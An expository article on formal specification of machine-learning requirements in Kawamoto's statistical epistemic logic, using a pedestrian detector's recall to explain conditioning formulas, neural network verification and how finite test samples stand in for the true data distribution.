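# Checking logical specifications on infinite datasets by finite test samples

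## Specifications, datasets and the true distribution

A specification states exactly what a system must do. For an ordinary program, it can cover every possible run. A sorting routine, for instance, must put any input in order, and an engineer can sometimes prove that it will. Systems that learn from data seldom meet such a strict requirement. A program that recognises objects in photographs will make some mistakes, so its developers ask for a success rate instead, such as 90%. The rate that matters is the one over all the data the system could encounter in use, but nobody has all that data. Testers therefore measure the rate on a finite set of examples and treat it as if it held for the whole.

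Whether this is justified depends partly on the form of the requirement and where the examples came from. Both are easier to discuss once the requirement is written as a formula.

### A pedestrian detector

Suppose an autonomous car has a component that takes a camera image and reports whether a pedestrian is crossing the road. Checking its reports requires an oracle, which supplies the correct answer for each item. Here the oracle is a person who looks at each image and labels it "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". We assume these labels are correct, although real labellers make mistakes.

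The requirement on the detector is that its recall exceed 0.9. Recall is the share of pedestrian images in which the detector reports a pedestrian. If *tp* (true positives) is the number of pedestrian images that the detector catches and *fn* (false negatives) the number that it misses, then

recall = tp / (tp + fn).

Images of empty roads do not affect recall. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would have perfect recall but be useless in a car, so engineers usually set a second requirement on precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct. The recall requirement alone is enough to show how the checking works. It is a strict inequality, so a recall of exactly 0.9 fails.

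### Two levels of formula

"Recall exceeds 0.9" combines claims about a single image (it contains a pedestrian, or the detector reports one) with a claim about a whole collection of images. Statistical epistemic logic, a formal language that Yusuke Kawamoto developed at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, has a separate level of formula for each kind of claim. *Statistical Epistemic Logic* (Kawamoto, 2019) defines the language's syntax and semantics.

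The lower level holds static formulas, which are true or false of one data item. Two are enough for the detector:

- h: the oracle finds a pedestrian in the image.
- ψ: the detector reports a pedestrian in the image.

"Not" (¬) and "and" (∧) combine these into larger static formulas. For example, a missed pedestrian is h ∧ ¬ψ. A given image either satisfies the formula or does not, so no probability is involved at this level. The symbol h does not need a mathematical definition either. In *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, Kawamoto (2019) concedes that nobody can write a formula for whether a picture shows a panda, and the logic takes the oracle's answer as given.

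The upper level holds formulas that are true or false of a whole dataset. Kawamoto first called them epistemic formulas, because the logic descends from logics of knowledge, and later, when he applied it to machine learning at greater length, dataset formulas. The basic one is P_I ψ. Here I is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, usually an interval, and P_I ψ is true of a dataset when the probability that an item drawn from it satisfies ψ lies in I. So P_(0.95, 1] ψ is true when more than 95% of the data satisfy ψ. (The round bracket excludes the end point and the square one includes it.)

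Two rules for negation follow from this definition. Negating P_I ψ means that the probability of ψ lies outside I. The formula P_I ¬ψ instead puts the probability of ψ in the mirrored interval, where each p in I is replaced by 1 − p, so "¬ψ has probability below 0.1" is equivalent to "ψ has probability above 0.9". A requirement on recall is therefore also a requirement on the miss rate, and a tester can count hits or misses, whichever is more convenient.

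P_I ψ alone cannot express recall, because recall is a probability among pedestrian images only. For that the logic has a conditioning operator, written ⊃. To evaluate h ⊃ φ on a dataset, one discards every item of which h is false, rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1, and evaluates φ on what remains. Write w for the dataset, w[s] for the probability of drawing item s from it, and w|h for the restricted dataset. Then, for every item s of which h is true,

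w|h[s] = w[s] / (the sum of w[s′] over all items s′ of which h is true),

and w|h[s] = 0 for every other item. The recall requirement becomes

h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ψ.

This means that, among images with pedestrians, the detector must report a pedestrian with probability greater than 0.9. Swapping the two static formulas gives ψ ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] h, which requires precision above 0.9. Conditions can also be nested. Putting a static formula for "taken on a snowy day" in front of the recall formula requires recall above 0.9 on those images.

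The symbol looks like the "if … then" of ordinary logic, but it stands for conditioning, which removes the cases where the first half is false before the probability is computed. Ordinary implication is true in those cases, so every image of an empty road would satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, the detector reports one". A detector tested mostly on empty roads would then score close to 1 even if it missed every pedestrian.

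If a dataset contains no pedestrian images, the restricted dataset does not exist, and Kawamoto's definition makes h ⊃ φ false. A test set without pedestrians therefore fails both the recall requirement and the opposite requirement, h ⊃ P_I ψ with I running from 0 to 0.9. This seems the right convention for a safety requirement, since a detector can't pass without being tested on pedestrians, but failing for this reason is not evidence that the detector is bad.

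The grammar allows P_I to apply only to static formulas. The language can therefore express "the recall exceeds 0.9" but not "with probability 0.95, the recall exceeds 0.9", which would put a probability on a dataset formula. This restriction follows from how Kawamoto interprets the logic.

### Worlds as datasets

Logicians usually use Kripke models to give meaning to statements about knowledge. A Kripke model consists of a set of possible worlds, a relation that links each world to those accessible from it, and a table of which basic statements are true in each world. Each world in Kawamoto's model is a probability distribution over states, whereas in most earlier models of knowledge it is a single state.

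Kawamoto's motivating example is a coin that is fair in one world and lands heads with probability 0.4 in another. Both worlds contain the same two states, heads and tails, and differ only in how probable those states are. The model assigns no probabilities to the worlds, not even equal ones. Kawamoto's reasons are that a defender in security has no prior probability for what an attacker will send, and that classical hypothesis tests in statistics use none for the hypotheses they compare. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's two approaches place probabilities either on the objects under discussion or on the possible worlds, whereas Kawamoto places them on the states inside a world.

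The detector's true recall is therefore a fixed number, either above 0.9 or not, and the logic cannot express that it is "probably" above 0.9. Someone willing to put a prior probability on the recall could reasonably find this too restrictive, and would need a different formalism.

Instead of such probabilities, the logic uses an operator K, for knowledge. Kφ is true at a world when φ is true at every world the observer cannot tell apart from it. A statistical distance between distributions determines which worlds those are. Kawamoto also uses K for detectors given noisy or manipulated images. Evaluating K requires looking at many datasets, whereas the recall requirement contains no K and can be evaluated on one.

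Kawamoto extended this approach to machine learning in the same year. In this version, each state represents a data item consisting of an input, the correct label according to the oracle, and the label that the classifier predicts. A world is a distribution over these items and corresponds to a test dataset. The notation w ⊨ φ ("φ holds at world w") then means that the system passes requirement φ when its inputs are drawn from w, which is checked by running the test on that dataset.

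An extended version followed in 2020, with a pedestrian detector as its running example. It defines a world as a finite or infinite collection of items, which may include duplicates, and the probability of an item as its number of occurrences divided by the size of the collection. Kawamoto uses an infinite collection to represent the true distribution of the data of interest, and a finite one for the dataset that a tester obtains by repeated independent draws from that distribution. (Dividing by an infinite size makes no literal sense, so it is safest to think of the infinite dataset as the distribution itself.) The same formula applies to both datasets, but in general it can be checked only on the finite one, which takes time proportional to the number of items.

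### Evaluating the formula on ten images

Suppose the tester has drawn ten images, the oracle has labelled them and the detector has run on each.

| Image | Oracle finds a pedestrian (h) | Detector reports a pedestrian (ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | no |
| 9 | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes |

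As a dataset, these ten images form a world in which each has probability 1/10. To evaluate the formula h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ψ, we first keep only the images of which h is true. This removes images 3 and 8, and rescaling gives each of the remaining eight probability 1/8. The detector reports a pedestrian in seven of them and misses the one in image 5, so the probability of ψ is 7/8, or 0.875. This is below the interval (0.9, 1], so the formula is false of this dataset and the detector fails the specification.

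Other formulas give different values on the same ten images. Accuracy, the probability that detector and oracle agree, is 9/10. Precision is 7/7, since all seven reports were correct. The ordinary implication "if h then ψ" is true of nine images out of ten. If the tester added ninety images of empty roads on which the detector reported nothing, the implication would be true of 99 images out of 100, but recall would still be 0.875.

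On a small set, the threshold allows no misses. A detector that misses one of eight pedestrian images fails, and so does one that misses one of ten, because the score must exceed 0.9 and nine out of ten is exactly 0.9. The detector can miss one and still pass only if there are at least eleven pedestrian images, since 10/11 is about 0.909.

### A language without a checking procedure

The calculation above shows whether the formula holds for ten images, but not what that implies about the true distribution. In his first paper on machine learning, Kawamoto states that he provides no methods for checking or guaranteeing the properties he formalises, and leaves testing algorithms to future work. He repeats this caveat in the 2020 version. He adds that most of the properties were already familiar in machine learning, and that his contribution is to write them as logical formulas. Other researchers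 started with testing. In *MLCheck*, Sharma and Ngonga Ngomo (2021) combined a language for stating properties of learned models with a technique that generates test cases for them.

Kawamoto's later tools check programs that perform statistical analysis. In *StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024), the programmer annotates the code with the conditions that a statistical test needs and the conclusion it supports, and the tool looks for missing conditions. *Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) extends the approach to Python programs and to methods that combine the results of several studies. Neither tool uses a set of images to decide whether a detector's recall on the true distribution exceeds 0.9.

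Many statistical tests assume that the population follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Kawamoto and colleagues hold that analysts cannot prove such a condition mathematically, because they know the population only through samples. They can only state the condition explicitly and judge it from background knowledge. Generalizing from ten images to all images depends on a condition of the same kind, about how the tester drew the images.

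### Independent draws and the binomial count

The draws are usually assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every image comes from the same distribution, here the true one. "Independent" means that no draw affects another, so learning that the detector missed the pedestrian in image 5 does not change the probability of a miss in image 6. Photographs picked at random from everything the cars meet would satisfy both conditions, but successive frames from one drive would not, because they show much the same scene.

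Under this condition the number of items that satisfy a static formula follows a simple law. Suppose that ψ has probability p on the true distribution and that the tester draws n items. Any particular sequence with j passes and n − j failures has probability p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), because independence allows the tester to multiply. Write C(n, j) for the number of orders in which j passes can fall among n draws. The probability of exactly j passes is then

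C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j).

A count that follows this law is a binomial variable, and the standard example is the number of heads in n flips of a coin. Kawamoto compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability 0.4. After one flip, nobody can tell which coin is which. After 500 flips, the fair coin will have given around 250 heads and the other around 200, and the ranges of likely counts hardly overlap.

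Recall depends only on the pedestrian images, and the number of these in a sample is random. Given that there are k of them, they behave like k independent draws from the distribution restricted to pedestrian images, so the number of detections among them is binomial with k in place of n and the true recall r in place of p. If k = 8, as in the table, and r = 0.95, so that the detector meets its requirement, the probability of exactly seven detections is 8 × 0.95^7 × 0.05, or about 0.28, and the probability of all eight is about 0.66. In practice, the tester doesn't know r and has to infer it from k and the number of detections.

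## Why a specification cannot be checked directly on an infinite dataset

The tester of the pedestrian detector wants to know whether h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ψ is true of the true distribution, and would rather find out directly than infer it from a sample. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, holds that nobody can do this "in general" when the dataset is infinite. He argues the point in a few lines, which come to four premises:

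1. Whether the formula is true depends on the probabilities of the items in the dataset.
2. Inspecting a dataset takes time proportional to the number of items.
3. Nobody can go through infinitely many items.
4. Nobody knows the distribution in any other form, such as an equation that would give the probabilities without inspection.

Checking only the first million images does not solve this problem, because they are a negligible share of an infinite collection. Whatever the recall on them, the remaining images could put the overall recall above or below 0.9. Kawamoto's qualifier "in general" is necessary, though, because some infinite datasets are easy to check.

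### Infinite datasets with a known distribution

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and writes down the number of tosses. The result can be any positive whole number, so there are infinitely many possible items, but the probability of the number n is 1/2^n. The static formula "the number is even" has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. So P_(0.3, 1] "even" is true, and we can calculate this without tossing a coin. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum.

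A direct check is therefore impossible because the distribution is assumed to be unknown; the dataset's infinite size alone would not prevent it. Kawamoto's wording fits this reading, since he introduces the finite sample for the case where "we cannot learn" the distribution.

A detector is harder to check than a coin because the tester also has to know the detector's output for each of infinitely many images. This may still be possible, because a trained neural network is a long formula with fixed numbers, and a program can bound its output over a whole range of inputs at once.

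### Proving a property of every input in a region

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

Consider a toy detector whose "image" is a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

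a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − b − 0.2.

It reports a pedestrian when y is positive. Suppose also that every image contains a pedestrian and that all brightness values are equally likely. This is an infinite dataset with a known distribution, and we want to know whether the recall exceeds 0.9.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper bound through the layers. If x lies between 0 and 1, then a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 and 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. These bounds are correct, but they do not determine the sign of y. They are also loose, because the lower bound combines the value of a for a black pixel with the value of b for a white one, and no single image has both.

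On a narrower range the bounds tighten. The program therefore splits the range, bounds y on each part, sets aside the parts where the sign is certain, and splits the others again. This is called branch and bound. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use it to bound probabilities, by adding up the probability of the parts that the program has already decided. A few splits of the toy detector's range give this:

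| Brightness x | Bounds on y | Detector's report | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | −0.2 to −0.075 | no pedestrian | 0.125 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | −0.075 to 0.05 | undecided | 0.125 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.3 | pedestrian | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.55 | pedestrian | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.55 | pedestrian | 0.25 |

The recall is between 0.75 and 0.875, so the detector certainly fails the requirement, even though one strip is undecided. (The exact recall is 0.8, since y is positive whenever x exceeds 0.2.) If the requirement had been a recall above 0.7, the same table would have proved that the detector meets it. The result does not rely on a sample, so it has no margin of error.

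Constraint solving is another way to get such proofs. A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with its output equal to its input. A programmer can therefore write the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, and use a solver to search for an input that satisfies them all and violates the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

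Either way, the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of on and off, and in the worst case a verifier has to consider a large part of them. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, report that verification is NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, meaning that every known method takes exponential time on some instances. Computing a probability is harder still. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a problem, while NP-hardness concerns only whether a solution exists. But Boetius and colleagues point out that worst-case hardness does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. In a case study with small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their program took 21 seconds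 on average, while an earlier one had needed 33 minutes.

### The reach of proofs in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, Huang and colleagues wrote that verifiers either handled small networks or relied on approximations. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has tracked progress since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bounds tighter than those of interval arithmetic. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters.

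Most of the image problems concern a tiny region around one image. In the benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, each colour value of a pixel may change by at most 1/255, which is a single step of brightness. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so the region contains up to 3^3072 images, or roughly 10^1465. No one could test them one by one, but a proof can cover them all. However, they would all look like the same picture to a person. The transformers also had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

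The competition's closest example to a pedestrian detector is a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. The main part of its network is much smaller than the original's, and it uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one of the detector's boxes still marks the same object however the pixels change within the limit. A proof of this property for one photograph and its near copies does not show that it holds for other photographs.

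Another benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report comes from an attempt to verify six networks on 10,000 test images each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases unresolved, including 14% of the cases for the worst network. That network classified 85.37% of the test images correctly, and for 60.28% the verifier proved that no permitted change to the image would make the network's answer wrong. Each proof is exact, but the 60.28% was measured on a finite test set. Using it as the rate for all images again estimates the distribution from a sample, which a direct check was meant to avoid.

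### What a proof about the detector would need

Some proofs do cover every input of interest, and they show what the pedestrian detector lacks. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, consider an idealised road with a centre line and two side lines. A camera at a fixed height can vary only its sideways position and its viewing angle, and a network has to estimate both from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. They proceed as follows:

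1. They divide the possible positions and angles into small tiles.
2. Each tile gives a range for the correct answer, because the position and angle are the answer.
3. The equations of the camera give a box that contains every image the camera could take from within the tile.
4. A verifier bounds the network's output over that box.
5. Comparing the output bounds with the range of correct answers gives the largest error possible in that tile.

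The largest of these errors over all tiles bounds the error on every image that the camera can take. The definition of the scene supplies the correct answers, so no human has to label the images. However, the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 steps per dimension, two dimensions take 10,000 tiles and ten would take 10^20, and a street with people in it varies in far more than ten dimensions.

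*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz et al., 2022) avoids the tiles by giving a constraint solver the equations for the measurements and the network in a single problem. In one example, a robot estimates its position in a room from two noisy distance readings. The noise is normally distributed, and therefore unbounded, so the paper considers only noise within three standard deviations. This range covers 99.73% of the probability for each reading and 0.9973², or 99.46%, for the pair. Within it, the solver proves that the estimate is never off by more than about four feet in either direction.

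Sidrane and colleagues present their 99.46% as certain, whereas sampling methods can claim such a share only at some level of confidence. They also object that sampling guarantees fail if the tester draws from a slightly wrong distribution. But the same objection applies to their own figure, which they concede depends on the assumed noise model. If the noise is not normal, the four-foot bound still holds for every reading within the limits, but the share of readings within the limits may be quite different from 99.46%.

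The pedestrian detector has no known distribution. It also has no mathematical definition of the correct answer, so a person has to label the images. Seshia (2021) asks in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Without a definition, a verifier can at most prove that the detector's report stays the same for images near one that a person has labelled. Yang and Rinard observe that a stable output may still be incorrect.

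The missing distribution would be a problem even if someone found a definition. Suppose we had a proof that the detector catches every pedestrian by day and exactly 70% at night. If a fifth of the pedestrian images are taken at night, its recall is 0.94 and it passes, but if half are, its recall is 0.85 and it fails. The tester cannot find the share of night images by analyzing the network, because it depends on when and where the cars drive.

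Seshia recommends starting with a requirement on the whole car, such as always staying more than a certain distance from any object. Such a requirement doesn't refer to images, and a simulator stores the positions of its objects, so engineers can largely avoid the problem of defining a pedestrian. He also presents Scenic, a programming language for describing probability distributions over traffic scenes. An engineer who uses Scenic knows the distribution, which gives some support to the objection that direct checks are possible after all. But the result of such a check applies to the scenes the engineer described, and someone still has to find out how closely real streets resemble them.

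### Finite datasets that are too large

One might also object that the data are not infinite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, and a user can type only finitely many prompts up to a given length into a language model. Kawamoto's formal definitions even require the set of possible items to be finite. In principle, then, one could finish inspecting every possible item.

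Checking every item can be impossible in practice even when the dataset is finite. The small YOLO images consist of 8,112 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^8112 possible images, a number with more than 19,000 digits. If a language model works with 100,000 different word pieces, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 pieces. A machine that had tested a billion items every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26. The checking time grows only in proportion to the number of items, but that helps little with numbers this large. The argument against direct checking therefore applies to any dataset with more items than anyone can go through, as well as to infinite ones.

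Unlimited speed would not rescue the check either. A list of all possible images contains each of them once, and nearly all of them look like random noise. Recall on the true distribution depends on how often the cars meet each image, and the list does not contain that information. The same goes for prompts, since users type some of them millions of times and will never type most of the others. (This is one reason why people who certify language models work with samples of prompts.)

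Inspecting every item shows whether a requirement holds for a particular finite collection, such as every image that a fleet of cars recorded last year. The obstacle is the labour involved, since labelling two million images at five seconds each takes almost 2,800 hours. The result would also apply only to last year's images.

### Why an infinite dataset has to be a distribution

An infinite dataset has no definite recall under Kawamoto's definition of probability, although we have assumed so far that it has one. He defines an item's probability as its count divided by the size of the collection. Because he allows only finitely many different items, an infinite collection must contain at least one of them infinitely often. That item's probability is then infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

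If we define the share of passes in an infinite dataset as the limit of the share among the first n items, the result depends on the order in which the items are listed. Suppose the dataset contains infinitely many pedestrian images that the detector catches and infinitely many that it misses. The recall approaches 0.9 if we repeatedly list nine catches and then one miss, but 0.5 if we alternate catches and misses. Both lists include every pedestrian image, because neither the catches nor the misses run out.

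Any other rate r between 0 and 1 is possible too. Start with either kind of image. After that, whenever the share of catches so far is below r, take the next catch, and otherwise take the next miss. The number of catches among the first n images then never differs from r·n by more than 1, so the share of catches is within 1/n of r and approaches it. Both kinds are taken infinitely often, so every image is eventually included. For a limit of 1, put the misses in places 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the catches in the remaining places; swapping the two kinds gives a limit of 0.

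The same images can therefore satisfy "recall exceeds 0.9" in one order and violate it in another. A collection has no inherent order, so it doesn't determine which answer is right. The infinite dataset has to be defined as a probability distribution from the start, with w[s] given for each item s rather than computed by counting. Kawamoto in effect does this when he interprets formulas, because he takes the worlds to be all the probability distributions over the items. The detector's recall on the true distribution is then a definite number, as long as pedestrian images have nonzero probability.

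### Infinitely many items and infinitely many datasets

The recall requirement concerns one dataset, however many items it has. Other requirements, such as those with the knowledge operator K, concern many datasets at once. The size of a dataset and the number of datasets are separate difficulties, because each dataset may be finite and quick to check even when there are infinitely many of them. Kawamoto mostly works with models of this kind. He accepts that testing formulas with K takes impractically long unless the number of worlds is small, and that nobody can list all the datasets an attacker might produce.

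Sampling does not obviously solve this problem. A tester can draw images from the true distribution, because the cars meet some images more often than others, but Kawamoto's model puts no probabilities on the datasets themselves, so there is no distribution from which to draw them. A tester can refute a claim about all datasets by finding one that violates the formula, but cannot prove the claim by finding datasets that satisfy it, no matter how many are tested. Proofs about regions are more useful for such claims. For example, if the attacker may change each pixel by at most 1/255, a verifier can check all the possible alterations of a given image together.

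A claim about every dataset is also much stronger than it looks. For example, the formula "recall exceeds 0.9" is false by convention on datasets without pedestrians, but it also fails on some of the remaining datasets. One of these contains only image 5 from the table of ten, in which the detector missed the pedestrian, so recall there is 0. Any other miss would provide a similar counterexample, so whether the threshold is 0.9 or lower, the detector could satisfy the requirement on all datasets with pedestrians only by never missing a pedestrian in any possible image.

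## How a finite sample stands in for the distribution

Since nobody can evaluate h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ψ on the true distribution, the tester evaluates it on a sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the formula and the detector.
2. Draw n items independently from the true distribution.
3. Have the oracle label the items, run the detector on them, and evaluate the formula on the resulting dataset, in which each item has probability 1/n.
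4. Take the truth value on this dataset as the truth value on the true distribution.

We call the outcome the plug-in verdict because the tester plugs the sample into the formula in place of the distribution. For the ten images in the earlier table, eight of which showed a pedestrian, the verdict was "violated". This could easily be wrong, because a single miss is enough for a false fail, and a detector with a true recall of 0.95 misses at least one of eight pedestrians with probability 1 − 0.95^8, or about 0.34.

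A larger sample makes this mistake rarer, but it makes the wrong verdict more likely for some other formulas, so we have to go through the operators one at a time.

### Why sample frequencies approach true probabilities

Suppose that ψ has probability p on the true distribution. Give each drawn item a score of 1 if it satisfies ψ and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average score is the frequency of ψ in the sample. The variance of one score (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance n·p(1 − p), and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². The average therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error:

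√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.95 it is 0.022 with 100 items and 0.0022 with 10,000.

Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the frequency differs from p by t or more with probability at most p(1 − p)/(n·t²). For any margin t > 0, this bound goes to 0 as n grows, which is the law of large numbers. A stronger version states that, with probability 1, the frequency eventually comes within the margin and stays there, but it does not specify how large the sample has to be.

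In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) use the law of large numbers to justify test accuracy as a measure of how a classifier does on the whole distribution. For example, they treat MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as a sample from the distribution of all handwritten digits. They concede in a footnote that, for the sample to be unbiased, the distribution might as well be that of digits written by American employees and high-school students. As a sample grows, its frequencies approach the probabilities of the distribution it is drawn from, which may not be the one the tester had in mind.

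The law also assumes that ψ does not depend on the sample, so the procedure first fixes the formula and the detector. A detector that has memorised the test images and reports a pedestrian only in those would have a recall of 1 on the sample but close to 0 on the true distribution. A larger test set would not reveal this if the detector had memorised that too. Real detectors are rarely this extreme, but developers who adjust a detector until it passes a particular test set risk a weaker form of the same problem. Kawamoto expresses the milder problem of overfitting by comparing a classifier's average error on test data with its average error on training data.

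### Probability thresholds

The plug-in verdict on P_I ψ eventually becomes and stays correct if the true probability p is not on the edge of I. If p is inside I, so is some margin around it. The frequency eventually stays within this margin, and from then on the verdict is "satisfied". If p is outside I, the same argument shows that the verdict is eventually "violated". A detector with a true recall of 0.95 will therefore pass the requirement on every sufficiently large sample, and one with 0.85 will fail it.

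The argument fails when the true recall equals the threshold. A detector with a true recall of exactly 0.9 violates the requirement that recall be above 0.9, but as the sample grows, its measured recall keeps moving between slightly above and slightly below 0.9. The probability of a false pass is 0.45 on 100 pedestrian images and 0.48 on 1,000, and it approaches one half as the sample grows. If the requirement is changed to "at least 0.9", the detector satisfies it, but nearly half of all large samples produce a false fail.

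A detector is unlikely to have a recall of exactly 0.9, and a wrong verdict about one that did would do little harm. Recalls close to 0.9 matter more in practice. If the true recall is 0.901, the verdict is eventually right, but the tester needs about 90,000 pedestrian images before the typical error is as small as 0.001, the distance from the threshold. On smaller samples, the verdict is unreliable in much the same way as if the recall were exactly 0.9.

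If the verdicts on two formulas are both right from some sample size on, so are the verdicts on their negations ("not") and on their conjunction ("and"). Kawamoto uses a conjunction to require that the detector's recall be above 0.9 in each of several situations, such as sunny and snowy days. Another of his formulas puts an upper limit on a classifier's average loss, where loss measures how bad a mistake is. The law of large numbers also applies to averages if the true average is finite, so this formula behaves like a threshold.

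His operator for transforming a dataset before testing it, Δ_T, needs more care. If T shrinks each image to a smaller size, a transformed sample is also a sample from the transformed distribution, so it can still stand in for that distribution. But T may also act on the dataset as a whole. Suppose T removes duplicates, and half of all images are copies of one picture. If the other images are all different, T reduces this picture's weight from about 1/2 to about 1/500 in a sample of 1,000, and to about 1/5,000 in a sample of 10,000. The formula then describes a different mixture for each sample size.

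### Exact values

The set I may also consist of one number. P_0.95 ψ is true when ψ has a probability of exactly 0.95, and since this interval has no inside, a true value of 0.95 is always on its edge. For the detector, compare the threshold formula h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ψ with the exact one, h ⊃ P_0.95 ψ. If the true recall is 0.95, both are true, and the plug-in verdict is right with these probabilities:

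| Pedestrian images | "Recall exceeds 0.9" | "Recall equals 0.95" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.972 | 0.180 |
| 101 | 0.988 | 0 |
| 1,000 | more than 0.999 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.999 | 0.018 |

With 101 images, the verdict is always wrong, because the detector would have to catch 95.95 of them for a recall of exactly 0.95. A match is possible only if the number of images is a multiple of 20. Even then, a larger sample makes a match less likely and a false fail more likely, because the probability is spread over more possible frequencies near 0.95.

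Kawamoto uses exact values in several examples, including a detector with a recall of 0.95 on sunny days and 0.8 on snowy ones. This is not a problem because the values record results on a test set. Requirements on the true distribution would need some tolerance, such as the interval [0.94, 0.96] instead of exactly 0.95.

The values 0 and 1 are exceptions. If the probability of a miss is 0, no sample contains a miss, and the verdict on "the miss rate is 0" is correct at every sample size. If the probability is positive, a miss eventually appears and the verdict is correct from then on, though this may take a very long time when misses are rare.

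### Formulas with a condition

When a requirement has a condition, only the items that meet the condition affect the verdict, and these may be a small part of the sample. Suppose recall must exceed 0.9 on snowy days. A sample of 1,000 images may contain just 40 snowy scenes with a pedestrian. At a true recall of 0.9, the measured recall has a standard deviation of 0.047 with 40 images, compared with 0.0095 with 1,000. A detector whose true recall in snow is only 0.8 would still have a probability of about 0.03 of catching 37 or more of the 40 and falsely passing.

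The law of large numbers still applies to recall in snow, which is the probability of a snowy scene with a detected pedestrian divided by the probability of a snowy scene with any pedestrian. As the sample grows, the observed frequencies approach these two probabilities, so their quotient approaches the true recall, provided the second probability isn't 0. The verdict is eventually right under the same condition as for plain thresholds, but the tester has to count the snowy scenes with pedestrians to know how much data the estimate is based on.

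The number of matching items in a sample is also random. If snowy pedestrian scenes make up 4% of the true distribution, a sample of 1,000 contains 40 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. A sample of 50 contains none with probability 0.96^50, or about 0.13. The formula is then false by the convention for datasets without a matching item, regardless of how the detector would perform in snow.

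Under this convention, two formulas that mean the same on ordinary datasets can have different truth values when no sample satisfies the condition. For example, "recall exceeds 0.9" can be written as h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ψ or as ¬(h ⊃ P_[0, 0.9] ψ), "it is not the case that recall is at most 0.9". On a test set without pedestrians, the formula in parentheses is false, so its negation is true and the untested detector passes. The first form, without the outer negation, is therefore safer.

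The tester will usually want to know whether the detector failed or the data were missing. The formula ¬(h ⊃ P_[0, 1] ψ) separates the two cases, because P_[0, 1] ψ is true of every dataset that exists, which means that the whole formula is true only if there are no pedestrian images. (Kawamoto suggests h ⊃ ⊥ for this purpose, where ⊥ is a formula that is always false. By his own definition of ⊃, however, h ⊃ ⊥ is false of every dataset, with or without pedestrians.)

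If snowy images are scarce, a tester who can choose where to sample can draw 1,000 independent items from the distribution restricted to snowy pedestrian scenes, because the specification's truth value depends only on that distribution. This is harder for precision, which considers only images where the detector reports a pedestrian, because the tester can't know which images those are before running the detector.

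### Comparisons between groups

Requirements of fairness compare what a classifier does for two groups. Kawamoto formalises several of them by means of total variation distance. For two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ over the possible outputs, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outputs:

D(μ₀, μ₁) = the maximum, over all sets R of outputs, of |μ₀[R] − μ₁[R]|.

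One of Kawamoto's examples compares a detector's outputs on images that show a man with its outputs on images that show a woman, where the person may or may not be crossing the road. The detector satisfies group fairness up to bias ε if the distance between its output distributions for the two groups is at most ε. Because the detector has only two outputs, "pedestrian crossing" and "no pedestrian crossing", this distance is the difference between the rates at which it reports a crossing in each group.

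Suppose the detector is perfectly fair and reports a crossing in half the images of each group, so the true distance is 0. If the tester draws 100 images of each group, the two counts will nearly always differ a little, and the sample distance will average about 0.056. With a limit of 0.05, even this fair detector fails whenever the counts differ by six or more, which happens with a probability of about 0.44.

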